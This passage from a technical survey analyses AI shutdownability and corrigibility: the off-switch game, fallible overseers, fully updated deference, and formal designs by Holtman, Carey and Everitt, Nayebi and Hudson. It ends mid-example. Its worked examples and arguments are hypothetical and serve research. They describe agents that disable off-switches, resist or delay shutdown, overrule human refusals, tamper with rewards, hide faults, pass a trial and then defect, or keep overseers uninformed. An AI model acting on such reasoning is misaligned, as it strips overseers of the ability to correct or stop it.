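A neutral agent allows shutdown because it ignores how its actions change the chance of being switched off, regardless of why people might want to switch it off. Another line of research keeps the ordinary expected-utility maximiser, with complete preferences, and tries to give it a reason to care about why people want to switch it off. If the agent wants what its overseer wants but is unsure what that is, the overseer's attempt to switch it off is evidence that the agent is about to make a mistake. Shutdownability might then follow from ordinary rationality, without a penalty for interference or a compensating term.

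### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is $U$. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act: it bypasses the human, for example by disabling the off-switch, and both receive $U$.
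- Do nothing: it switches itself off, and both receive 0.
- Defer: it announces the action and waits. If the human approves, both receive $U$, and if the human switches the robot off, both receive 0.

Because the payoffs are shared, the robot has no goal of its own to protect. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example from Stuart Russell, one of its inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. He thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, all equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and the value is 0. Deferring therefore has an expected value of $0.6 \times 30 = 18$.

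The general result needs only two numbers. Let $G$ be the average of $U$ with every negative value replaced by 0, and let $L$ be the average loss, counted as a positive number, with every gain replaced by 0. In the hotel example, $G = 18$ and $L = 0.4 \times 20 = 8$. Acting is worth $G - L$ and doing nothing is worth 0. Deferring to a human who never errs is worth $G$, because she blocks exactly the losses. Deferring therefore beats the better of the other two options by

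$$G - \max\{G - L,\, 0\} = \min\{G, L\}.$$

"The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al.) proves that a robot never expects to do worse by letting a rational human decide whether to switch it off, and expects to do better whenever it thinks its action could either help or harm. This holds even if the robot is highly confident in its plan.

The result depends on the human's choice carrying information about $U$. If lightning disabled the robot half the time regardless of $U$, waiting would be worth 5 to Rob, compared with 10 for booking at once. Similarly, a robot that believes its overseer switches it off at random has no reason to keep the switch working.

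### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the booking is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$(1-e)G - eL = 18 - 26e,$$

which falls below 10 once $e$ exceeds 8/26, or about 0.31. In general, deferring is the best option only if

$$e < \frac{\min\{G, L\}}{G + L}.$$

The more confident the robot, the fewer mistakes it will put up with.

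| Robot's belief about the value | Act | Defer to an unerring human | Error rate at which deference ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Anything from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| Certainly 20 | 20 | 20 | 0% |

A constant error rate is a harsh model, since people make fewer mistakes when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler one, in which the human approves an action with probability

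$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how erratic she is. With $\beta = 10$, she approves an action worth 20 about 88% of the time but an action worth 2 only 55% of the time. In the hotel example, she would err in about 14% of cases, and deferring would still be worth 16.5. A constant error rate of 14% would reduce it to 14.4.

The gentler model doesn't remove the limit, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not always want it removed. They imagine an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. Putting an off-switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible, because the car knows quite well what it should do and the child does not.

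Designers might try to preserve deference by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. That makes the robot worse at its job, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance in which a robot that is too certain and believes the human is irrational has less reason to let her switch it off, while one that is too uncertain keeps asking her and is too inefficient to be useful.

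The robot also has to estimate how often the human errs, and it can get this wrong. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, rebuild the game so that the robot learns the human's utility from her choices between pairs of options. They prove that with an imperfectly rational human, the robot stays under supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about her utility. They also point out that companies that train language models on human preferences often require people to pick one of two answers, even if they cannot compare them. Someone who cannot compare the answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that mistakes this inconsistency for error will overestimate her error rate and stop deferring too soon.

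Rob will defer only if the gain from deferring also exceeds any loss from asking. In the second row of the table, deferring to an unerring human gains only 0.5, so Rob would book without asking if the delay lost 0.6.

### Listening is different from deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a classic result that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good showed that learning something before deciding never lowers an agent's expected utility if the agent maximises expected utility, is certain to update its beliefs correctly, and can learn without giving up any utility to do so. Neth raises two objections to the comparison.

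The first is that an AI agent may not satisfy Good's assumptions. It might follow a decision theory that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as many people seem to, or one that uses imprecise probabilities. It might also doubt that it will update correctly, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and its own reasoning process can fail. Agents of all three kinds can rationally turn down free information.

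Suppose, for example, that an action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −10, and that the human answers correctly nine times out of ten. Deferring leads to −10 with probability 0.05, to 0 with probability 0.5, and to 4 with probability 0.45, so its ordinary expected value is 1.3. A risk-averse agent might instead start from the worst outcome and multiply each improvement by the square of the chance of getting it:

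$$-10 + 0.95^2 \times 10 + 0.45^2 \times 4 \approx -0.17.$$

This agent would rather switch itself off, for a certain 0, than ask. That makes it less useful but hardly dangerous.

This part of Neth's objection is weaker in the original game. If the human never errs and the robot automatically carries out her decision, deferring does at least as well as acting or doing nothing, whatever $U$ turns out to be. An agent needs no particular decision theory, and no updating, to reach that conclusion. The unusual decision theories matter once the human's answers can mislead, or once the robot decides for itself after hearing them.

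Neth's second objection also concerns misleading answers, but it applies even if the agent satisfies all of Good's assumptions. Rob might mishear Alice, or Alice might lie, bargain, or deceive herself about what she likes. In Neth's example, Rob believes that the booking is worth between −10 and 90, so an error rate of just 2% makes deferring worse than booking outright, with expected values of 39.7 and 40. Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's opinion, but he would ignore it. If she says no, he thinks there is a 16% chance that she sent the wrong signal. Because a good booking would gain far more than a bad one would lose, booking still has an expected value of 2.8.

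Good's theorem therefore gives Rob a reason to listen, but not to obey. If he defers, he loses the option to book anyway after hearing a refusal.

Neth accepts that Rob is right to overrule a person who probably misspoke, provided that Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. In Neth's example, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it is confident enough that people would accept this, it goes ahead without asking.

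The same threshold limits the argument by Thorstad that an urgent request would persuade many agents to shut down.

### An error the human cannot correct

Rob's beliefs in these examples are at least about the right quantity. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey asks what happens if the programmers make a mistake in the reward function itself. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. The agent maximises a reward that only the human knows, and learns about that reward from her actions.

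In Carey's basic scenario, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value is correct and gives the agent orders. The agent has the correct reward function in 90% of cases, but in the other 10% a sign error makes it read −50 as +54. The faulty agent can infer from the human's orders whether the risky action is worth 2 or, as it believes, 54, but it prefers that action to the safe one either way. It cannot learn about the sign error from anything she does. One run in twenty therefore ends in a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The remaining runs yield at most 2 each and raise the average by at most 1.9, so no strategy gives the human a positive expected result.

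Adding an off-switch to this scenario doesn't help if the faulty agent decides for itself whether to obey. Carey then tries the usual patches, but each leaves at least one of the 2015 requirements unmet.

| Design | What goes wrong | Requirement broken |
|---|---|---|
| The agent weighs a shutdown order as evidence | The faulty agent carries on regardless | An incentive to shut down after a press |
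| Fixed code makes it obey at the switch, but it can take a route that avoids the switch | The faulty agent takes that route | No incentive to prevent a press; obedient subagents |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Even the correct agent shuts down instead of working | No incentive to cause a press |
| The same, with naive compensation for shutdown | The faulty agent avoids the switch if the detour pays even slightly | No incentive to prevent a press; obedient subagents |

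The requirement about subagents appears because taking the detour is much like turning oneself into an agent that has no switch.

Fixed code does work if the agent can't avoid the switch. The human orders the safe action, and if the agent starts to take the risky one, she orders it to shut down. She gets 1 from a correct agent and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. Her safety then doesn't depend on whether the agent understands why she wants it to stop.

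Testing the agent's model before trusting it does not solve the problem either. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard in which the agent follows orders for a trial period, then acts on its own judgment only if its model predicted those orders well. Carey imagines an agent whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human orders the good action every time, so the model predicts the orders perfectly and the agent passes the trial. It then performs the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the agent will ignore every later shutdown order.

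None of this refutes the theorem, which assumes that the agent's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey objects that people want an off-switch for when such assumptions fail. He would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if much of the rest of the system is wrong, together with an agent that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks researchers could probably describe such a system within CIRL, but the agent's incentive to accept shutdown would then have to survive errors in the reward function, and an incentive based on the value of information does not.

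### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a rational human, shared payoffs and free feedback.

In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. It knows whether the code is legacy or modern, but not which operating system the human's computer runs. The human knows the operating system but not the type of code. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

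| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, a human with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 from running the code and refuses, while a human with version 2.0 expects 2 and approves, so the overall expected payoff is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers only about modern code. When asked, the human still refuses with version 1.0 and approves with version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4$. A perfectly cooperative assistant working with a perfectly rational human should therefore sometimes act without asking her.

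Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant loses nothing by always deferring if the human knows everything the assistant knows, as in the original game, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, deference need not increase steadily as the human learns more. A second example has three versions of the system and two types of code, A and B.

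| Human's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. Suppose she can see only the first digit of the version number. The best arrangement is then for the assistant always to ask and for her to approve only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If she can see the whole number, always asking is worth 7/6, but the assistant does better by running type A without asking and asking her only about type B. She then blocks only the combination worth −5, and the average rises to 4/3.

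Deferring works here partly as a signal, because the human can infer from being asked that the code is type B. If the assistant in the first example could tell her which type of code it has, it would not need this signal. It could always defer, and they would earn 2. However, a communication channel too narrow to convey everything the assistant knows can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which allowing one more possible message causes an assistant to go from always deferring to almost never deferring.

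What the human infers from being asked only partly explains these reversals, because similar ones occur with a human who infers nothing from it. With such a human, more information can even lower the shared payoff, so the assistant may have a reason to keep her uninformed. Doing so would come close to what the 2015 requirements, which are stated in ordinary language, forbid.

In every example with a fully rational human, the human is better off on average when the assistant bypasses her. These examples show that serving someone's interests is different from remaining under her control, even for an agent with no conflicting goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes a design for an agent intended to keep deferring to the human in this game.

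### Fully updated deference

So far the agent has had one chance to ask, but an agent that runs for a long time can also reduce its uncertainty by watching people. Suppose it eventually becomes certain that an action is worth 20, and the human errs one time in ten. Acting is worth 20 and deferring is worth $0.9 \times 20 = 18$, so the agent bypasses her. Even if she never erred, the agent would be indifferent between acting and deferring, because it would learn nothing new from her answer.

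Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* names this difficulty and argues that it arises well before the agent has finished learning. Suppose an agent knows that either paperclips or staples are what matters, with equal probability. If it guesses, or makes some of each, it expects a value of 5. If it lets people shut it down, they will pursue the right goal less efficiently and achieve 6. But it could also avoid shutdown, find out from people which goal is right, and then pursue that goal efficiently for a value of 10. As long as finding out uses up less than 4, this is the best option, so the agent has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is uncertain about the goal.

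The same thing happens to Rob if Alice errs 20% of the time. Deferring is worth $18 - 5.2 = 12.8$, which beats booking at once, but he expects 18 if he can disable the switch, learn her true preference another way and then decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their conclusion, noting that their result assumes the human's use of the switch is the only source of information about the objective.

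Designers might try to make the agent's remaining uncertainty impossible to resolve. According to Arbital, this undermines the original reason to defer. The agent preferred shutdown to guessing because it believed that people, left to themselves, would pursue whatever is truly valuable. An agent that believes this can learn what is valuable from people's behaviour, and one that doesn't has no reason to leave matters to them. If no observation can reduce its uncertainty, the agent averages over the possibilities and behaves as if it had one fixed utility function.

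The overseers also cannot easily repair a faulty learning rule. If an agent expects its current rule to lead it to one goal, it will judge a new rule that leads to a different goal as a loss by the standards of the current one. It therefore has the same reason to resist the new rule as an ordinary maximiser has to resist a change of goal.

### A wrong prior, or an impossible demand

Russell answered the argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky, reproduced in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The post illustrates the problem with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI asks people what the colour is, learns that it is red, and has no further use for them. Russell replied that an AI could become certain of such a goal only if its prior, the beliefs it starts from, gave zero probability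 to everything people really want. That would be a mistake in the prior, not a problem caused by uncertainty about values. He added that if the prior excludes the truth but includes something very close to it, people might get 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve alone.

He also denied that an AI could get around his theorem by staying on to learn. "Keep observing" is itself an action, so unless the AI is already certain what people would say, it will propose to keep observing and let them decide. This is correct under the theorem's assumptions, but with a human who errs 20% of the time, the comparison is again 12.8 against 18.

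Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks every learning rule anyone can currently state would by then have settled on something far from human values. If somebody did find the right rule, the result would be what he calls an aligned sovereign, an AI that does what people want without needing their permission, but it would still not let them edit the rule.

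Russell and Yudkowsky are largely answering different questions. Russell is right that the harm comes from the prior. If the agent's certainty is justified and the action is worth 20, people gain 2 on average when it overrules a fallible human. But Yudkowsky is right that this doesn't give people a working off-switch, because they need one most when the prior is wrong and nobody has noticed.

Some defenders of the uncertainty approach reject the demand for unlimited deference. They argue that a rational agent cannot let people change its mind forever without ever concluding that they are confused or insincere. In everyday use, "corrigible" describes someone who accepts correction for good reasons, which doesn't require deferring without limit. On this view, a good reasoner remains correctable because new evidence can always change its mind, however much evidence it has already seen. If frightened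 people try to shut it down, it should suspect that it has missed something.

How much protection this gives depends on how confident the agent is and how often the human errs. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that an action is worth 20, gives the remaining 0.1% to its being worth −20, and knows that the human errs one time in ten. Each independent refusal by the human multiplies the odds of the bad case by nine, so the agent still favours acting after three refusals and gives way only after the fourth. An agent that gave the bad case zero probability would never give way. The first agent is corrigible in the everyday sense, since enough evidence changes its mind, but it is not shutdownable, because the human wants it to stop at the first refusal.

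The stronger demand is not impossible either. An agent cannot derive unlimited deference from its expectation of learning something, because that expectation runs out. But the fact-finding agent that loses 1,000 for every act of interference leaves the button alone whether or not it has anything left to learn, because its deference comes from what it values. The arguments in this debate therefore show that one justification for deference is conditional, but they reveal no contradiction in deferring.

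The justification for deferring matters when the agent is certain that its action is worth 20. Always deferring loses 2 on average if the agent is right, but reduces the average loss from 20 to 2 if the action is really worth −20. Overseers should therefore want the agent to always defer if they see more than a 10% chance that it is mistaken. Because the agent is certain it is right, it can never justify this rule by its own calculation.

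## Formal agents that satisfy the requirements

The fact-finding agent with a penalty for interference leaves the button alone only because its designers labelled the acts of interference in advance. Several researchers have designed agents that rely less on such labels, and proved that these agents meet published lists of requirements. If such a proof is correct, the requirements are consistent as its author states them. How much this shows about corrigibility depends on how far the author had to change the requirements to get the proof.

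### An indifferent agent and six requirements

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, by Koen Holtman, adds a sixth requirement to the five formal ones from 2015. The agent must have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators it needs to shut down at least minimally well. This addresses the case where a utility-indifferent agent lets the emergency brake decay.

Holtman's example is an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. At the end of the sixth step, people decide that petrol car production should stop, so they press a button that makes each new petrol car count as −2. The agent can instead build nine petrol cars in a step and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. An agent that simply maximises these rewards lobbies for delay. When one lobbying action delays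 the press by two steps, the agent alternates between lobbying and full production, and the button is never pressed.

To remove this incentive, the agent receives a compensating term when someone presses the button,

$$f(x) = V_N(x) - V_S(x).$$

Here $V_N(x)$ is what an agent with the normal reward could expect from the current state $x$, and $V_S(x)$ is the same for an agent with the shutdown reward. In the 2015 version, the compensation depended on what the agent expected if nobody pressed the button. Holtman's depends on the state in which the press happens, so the agent no longer gains by managing the news. If the agent builds the arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails, the compensation after tails is what a normal agent could expect given tails, which is 0. The agent therefore expects 5 with or without the arm and has no reason to build it. In the factory, the compensated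 agent did no lobbying at any of the five levels of lobbying power Holtman compared.

Holtman meets the sixth requirement by subtracting 10,000 from the normal reward in any state from which an agent with the shutdown reward could not achieve a minimum value. With this penalty, the agent gives up one petrol car to protect the machinery for electric cars, which it needs only after the button is pressed. Without the penalty, it lets the machinery fail.

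Holtman also places the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent or anything else could alter it. The agent judges the future by its current function, so it normally has a reason to keep all of that function, including the part that governs shutdown. Holtman attributes some of the negative findings from 2015 to a model in which the agent could not lose its utility function and so had no reason to protect it.

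The main theorem needs three constraints:

- The agent's best action always leaves its reward function intact.
- The rewards do not depend on which reward function is installed in the agent.
- The rest of the world does not react to which reward function is installed either.

Under these constraints, the agent acts exactly like one with the normal reward (including the penalty) before a press and one with the shutdown reward after it. In the proof, when someone has just pressed the button, the agent expects $V_S$ from shutting down plus compensation of $V_N - V_S$, which adds up to $V_N$. Before the press, it therefore calculates the same values as an agent that nobody will ever stop.

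This proves that the agent shuts down when told to and otherwise pursues its normal goal. For the other four requirements, Holtman relies mainly on simulations and informal argument. The agent is merely indifferent to the button, so designers have to ensure that interfering with it always uses up resources. In the simulations, the agent left the button alone when interfering cut that step's production by 1%, but pressed or disabled it when interfering increased production by 1%.

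The requirement about subagents also has a gap. The penalty stops the agent from building an unstoppable assembly line for petrol cars, but not one for petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counts only finished cars. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer helpers that they can stop and redirect, since their own plans may change. That is plausible, but it gives the agent no reason to let people control those helpers.

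The constraints can also fail. In one simulation, a magical cat offers the agent petrol cars in return for deleting the compensating term. The agent accepts once the offer reaches six cars, and then lobbies. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raises this threshold to 5,006 cars. If the world can react to the installed reward function, the agent can also build a device that would sabotage electric-car production if it detected the pure shutdown reward. The device never goes off, because the agent keeps its combined reward function even after the button is pressed. But the device lowers $V_S$, which raises the compensation. Holtman gives a revised design that does not need the constraint that the world cannot react to the reward function.

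The agent's indifference also makes it waste production time. It will interrupt production in the sixth step to install a better petrol line that it never gets to use, because people ban petrol cars at the end of that step.

In the second version of the paper, from 2020, Holtman reports a more serious limitation. An agent described in a follow-up paper provably satisfies all six requirements and still does some "lobbying for other reasons". This may happen because the theorem guarantees only that, before the press, the agent acts as a normal agent would. Suppose a public campaign for petrol cars earns the factory a subsidy worth one extra car per step, and also makes people take longer to agree on the ban. A normal agent would run the campaign for the subsidy, so the indifferent agent does too. The campaign delays the press, but the agent still meets the formal requirements, because they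 rule out only an incentive to delay it and the agent has none. Holtman accepts that such an agent is less corrigible than one would like.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt define a property of behaviour instead of designing a utility function. In their model, the agent acts, the human either requests shutdown ($H = 0$) or does not, and the agent acts again. The system then either shuts down ($S = 0$) or keeps running, and the human receives utility $U$. The model separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, so an agent that agrees to stop but leaves its subagents running has not shut down.

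An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: $P^{\pi}(S = 0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 0)) = 1$. If anything at all led the human to request shutdown, the system would certainly shut down. The "do" extends this to requests that the human never makes in practice.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human is vigilant, and so requests shutdown whenever continuing looks worse.
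- Caution: $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$. On average, shutting the system down does no harm.

Without the caution requirement, an agent could avoid shutdown while remaining perfectly obedient. For example, it could take over a hospital's ventilators so that switching it off would kill the patients. A vigilant human would then never request shutdown.

The theorem says that a shutdown-instructable agent gives the human an expected utility of at least 0, where 0 stands for whatever level the human considers neutral. To prove it, divide the situations the human might face into two groups. Where continuing looks worse than shutdown, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient system stops, so the human gets the utility of shutdown. Everywhere else, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. Averaging over both groups gives

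$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0.$$

In the earlier example with one faulty agent in five, letting every agent run was worth −1.2 to the human. An agent that reports its faults and obeys is worth no more than that if the human never presses the button, but it is worth $0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ if the human is vigilant. The agent behaves identically in both cases and is equally obedient and cautious, but it is shutdown instructable only with the vigilant human. Carey and Everitt therefore describe shutdown instructability as a joint property of agent and human. An engineer cannot certify the agent alone, because replacing a vigilant supervisor with a careless one can remove the property even if the software stays the same.

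The three conditions are consistent. If shutdown is harmless, an agent that switches itself off at once meets all of them. It is obedient and cautious, and the human is automatically vigilant because continuing is never worse than shutdown. The conditions omit two requirements from the 2015 list, that the agent do useful work and that it not cause its own shutdown. Carey and Everitt also give a more useful example, a chatbot that neither manipulates its user nor ignores a request to stop, and that has an expected utility of 1/2. Their definition gives a guarantee that the 2015 list lacked, but it covers only one kind of correction.

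### An impossibility result for a single reward

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, begins with a result that seems to rule out any design like Holtman's. It concerns agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which each later step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before. According to the result, no single reward function lets such an agent meet all five formal requirements of 2015 in every environment with these features:

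- a shutdown action, after which the reward is 0 forever;
- a tampering action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant $\bar r$, more than twice the highest genuine reward;
- catastrophic states, which people consider bad but in which every action earns a positive reward.

The appendix derives one failure from each feature. Shutdown is worth 0, so the agent does not choose it if continuing is worth more. This is true, but the requirement is about shutting down after someone presses the button, and a reward function can take the press into account. For example, it can give −1 for every step in which the agent stays on after the press. Leaving tampering aside, continuing is then worth less than 0, so the agent shuts down.

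Tampering is worth $\bar r / (1 - \gamma)$. If genuine rewards never exceed 1, $\bar r$ is 3 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the agent gets 30 by tampering and at most 10 by working. It therefore abandons its task and tampers as soon as it can, whatever its original reward function was. This argument assumes that the agent values the numbers it will receive after tampering. Holtman's agent instead judges the future by its current reward function. It would evaluate tampering by the number of cars the factory would build afterwards, so a larger number in its reward channel would not make tampering more attractive.

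For catastrophes, Nayebi adds a state with a reward of $\bar r/2$ that the agent can reach only by passing through a catastrophic state, so the best policy goes through the catastrophe. This failure cannot happen in the same environment as the previous one, because an agent that could tamper would do that instead. It also does not clearly violate the 2015 list, which requires the agent to maximise $U_N$ even though its authors expected $U_N$ to be flawed.

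### Five ranked utilities

Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five utilities with decreasing weights. The agent plays a single round of the off-switch game, in which it can also send messages.

| Utility | Highest value | Lowest value | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting | −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 7 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the chance that the switch works stays the same | −1 | 5 |
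| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true | −1 if any is false | 4 |
| Low impact | 0 if the move leaves a set of other goals as achievable as before | −1 | 3 |
| Task | $+B$ | $-B$ | 1 |

The low-impact term adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that cannot observe everything. The example weights satisfy the theorem's conditions if $B = 1$ and the low-impact term is either 0 or −1.

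Theorem 1 states that every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells only the truth, has no measured side effects, and does the task as well as it can within those limits. The proof compares the worst result of good behaviour with the best result of bad behaviour. With the example weights, an agent that waits gets at least $7 - 4 - 3 - 1 = -1$, even if it lies, causes side effects and fails at its task. An agent that acts at once gets at most $-7 + 4 + 1 = -2$, so an optimal agent always waits. The same method shows that it does not lie, because waiting honestly is worth at least 7 and waiting dishonestly at most 4.

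Unlike the designs based on uncertainty, this agent defers however often the human errs, because it values waiting for its own sake.

The theorem covers only some of the requirements on the 2015 list. Under the rules of the game, the human's refusal stops the action, so the agent never has to shut anything down. The requirement to pursue the task now applies only to the agent's messages. Among the permitted true statements, the agent picks those that lead to the highest expected task utility, given how the human will respond. If the task utility is flawed, the agent can get a bad action approved by mentioning only its advantages.

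The 2026 workshop version of the paper answers that the low-impact term blocks statements that are true but misleading. One of the auxiliary goals in that term is meant to penalise any change the agent causes in the probability of an "off" press, compared with doing nothing. But an honest report of a fault also changes this probability, so the agent would lose utility by making one. The formula measures only the highest probability of shutdown that any behaviour of the environment could produce, which neither honest nor misleading reports change.

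The proof also assumes that the agent can always achieve a low-impact score of 0. Suppose the human approves an action worth 1 that unavoidably makes one of the auxiliary goals harder to achieve, for the full penalty of 3. The agent then gets −2 from these two terms. If the human refuses, the agent gets no penalty and at worst −1 for the task. It therefore has a reason to choose true statements that make the human refuse, even though it is meant to be useful.

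### Is a weighted sum still one utility function?

The workshop version acknowledges that the agent adds its five utilities together, but holds that the gaps between the weights avoid the impossibility result for a single reward. However, the agent maximises

$$U_A(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \alpha_i\, U_i(h),$$

where $h$ is the history of the round and $\alpha_i$ are the weights. This assigns one number to each history, so it is an ordinary utility function, and an agent that maximises its expected value satisfies all four VNM axioms.

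Unlike the weighted sum, a strict ranking would violate the continuity axiom, because the agent would refuse to give up any amount of truthfulness for any gain in the task. With finite weights, the sum behaves like a ranking only because the task utility is bounded and every violation has a minimum size. If the smallest possible side effect scored −0.01 instead of −1, a low-impact weight of 3 would make it count for only 0.03. The agent would accept that side effect for a small gain in the task, and designers would have to raise the weight above 200 to prevent it.

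The five-part agent succeeds because its reward depends on things the original rewards ignored, such as whether it waited and whether it told the truth, and because the game has no tampering action. If we add one, the agent fails as before. With the example weights, it can get at most $7 + 4 + 1 = 12$ in a round, so a tampering action with a reward of 25 would be its best choice. Under the impossibility result's assumptions, the action would give that reward whatever the five utilities contained.

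Separate utilities could help if the agent could tamper only with the task reward, and a strict ranking or fixed bound kept that reward from outweighing the other utilities. The workshop version also adds an auxiliary goal of keeping the agent's values unchanged. This gives the agent a reason not to tamper, but only if it judges tampering by its present values. The impossibility result therefore depends on what the reward can measure and on how the agent values a future in which someone has changed its reward, rather than on the reward being a single number.

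### Errors, many rounds and net benefit

A trained agent would have only approximate versions of these utilities, and would not maximise them perfectly. Nayebi shows that the probability of acting without approval, lying or causing side effects is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right).$$

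The $\Delta$s are the guaranteed margins by which good behaviour outscores the alternatives, which are 1, 3 and 1 with the example weights. If the planning error $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ and the error in the learned utility $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ are both 0.01, the bound is $7/3 \times 0.05$, or about 12%. The abstract describes the learning error as a mean squared error, but the theorem requires the error to be small for every possible history. This matters because a model can be accurate on average and still badly wrong about the rare situation in which deference matters most.

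Another theorem extends the design to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. New agents inherit the five utilities because the model defines the action of creating them that way, so the requirement about subagents holds by stipulation. The theorem also needs each margin to exceed everything the agent could gain or lose in later rounds. According to the appendix, designers can arrange this if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1/3, and must otherwise clip the rewards. In fact the ranking of the weights makes the condition much stricter. If the low-impact weight is 1, the three weights above it must add up to more than 3.5, and the condition becomes

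$$1 > \frac{2 \times 4.5\,\gamma}{1 - \gamma},$$

which requires $\gamma$ to be below 1/10. Such an agent gives a reward two steps away less than 1% of its value, so it hardly plans at all. The appendix recommends clipping for more patient agents, but does not work out whether the margins would survive it.

Nayebi also proves with two examples that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent. In the first, the action is worth −2 to the human and shutdown is worth −1, but a careless human approves everything. A fully corrigible agent waits, tells the truth, gets approval and causes a loss of 2. In the second, the action is slightly beneficial, and the agent disables the switch and acts without asking. The human gains, but the agent is not corrigible. Like shutdown instructability, corrigible behaviour guarantees a benefit only if the human is vigilant. Nayebi uses the theorem from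 *Human Control* to show that the five-part agent benefits the human over a single round if the human is vigilant and shutdown is harmless on average.

The guarantee for many rounds applies in almost no cases. It requires the worst expected task utility in a safe round to be at least $B$, which is also the highest task utility possible. Even an agent that always achieved this maximum would need to have no errors. A better proof might give a stronger guarantee.

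### A goal that accepts updates

The designs so far concern stopping an agent or a particular action. *Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, covers changes of goal in general and treats shutdown as the case where the new goal is to shut down immediately. A goal here is a reward function and a discount factor. The agent's current goal is part of the state of the world, so people can replace it.

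Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same in a world where official update signals had no effect. The formal definition requires this for every choice of the situations in which the signals have no effect. An agent that hides a fault only because reporting it would trigger an update does not have a corrigible goal, since it would have no reason to hide the fault if updates never took effect.

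The definition is also stricter than ordinary usage. Suppose an agent expects people to shut it down tonight and chooses a short project that it can finish in time. It would have chosen a longer one if the shutdown signal had no effect, so its goal counts as incorrigible. Under this definition, a corrigible agent has to ignore the updates it expects when choosing what to do, as utility-indifferent agents do.

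The transformation turns an ordinary goal $G$ into a corrigible one in three steps.

1. The new agent cares only about its immediate reward. That reward is the total that an agent pursuing $G$ would expect in the long run from the chosen action, so the new agent still acts with foresight, but gains nothing later by keeping its goal.
2. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or reject updates, and rejecting them uses up nothing. The reward is always calculated as if it had rejected them.
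3. The agent receives a small bonus $\delta$ for choosing to accept.

The new reward for a base action $a$ is therefore

$$R_C = Q_G(a, \text{reject}) + \delta \cdot [\text{accept}],$$

where $Q_G$ is the long-run value under the original goal, and the bracket is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 otherwise. Suppose a task is worth 10, a human will certainly try to stop it, and disabling the off-switch uses up 1. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are as follows.

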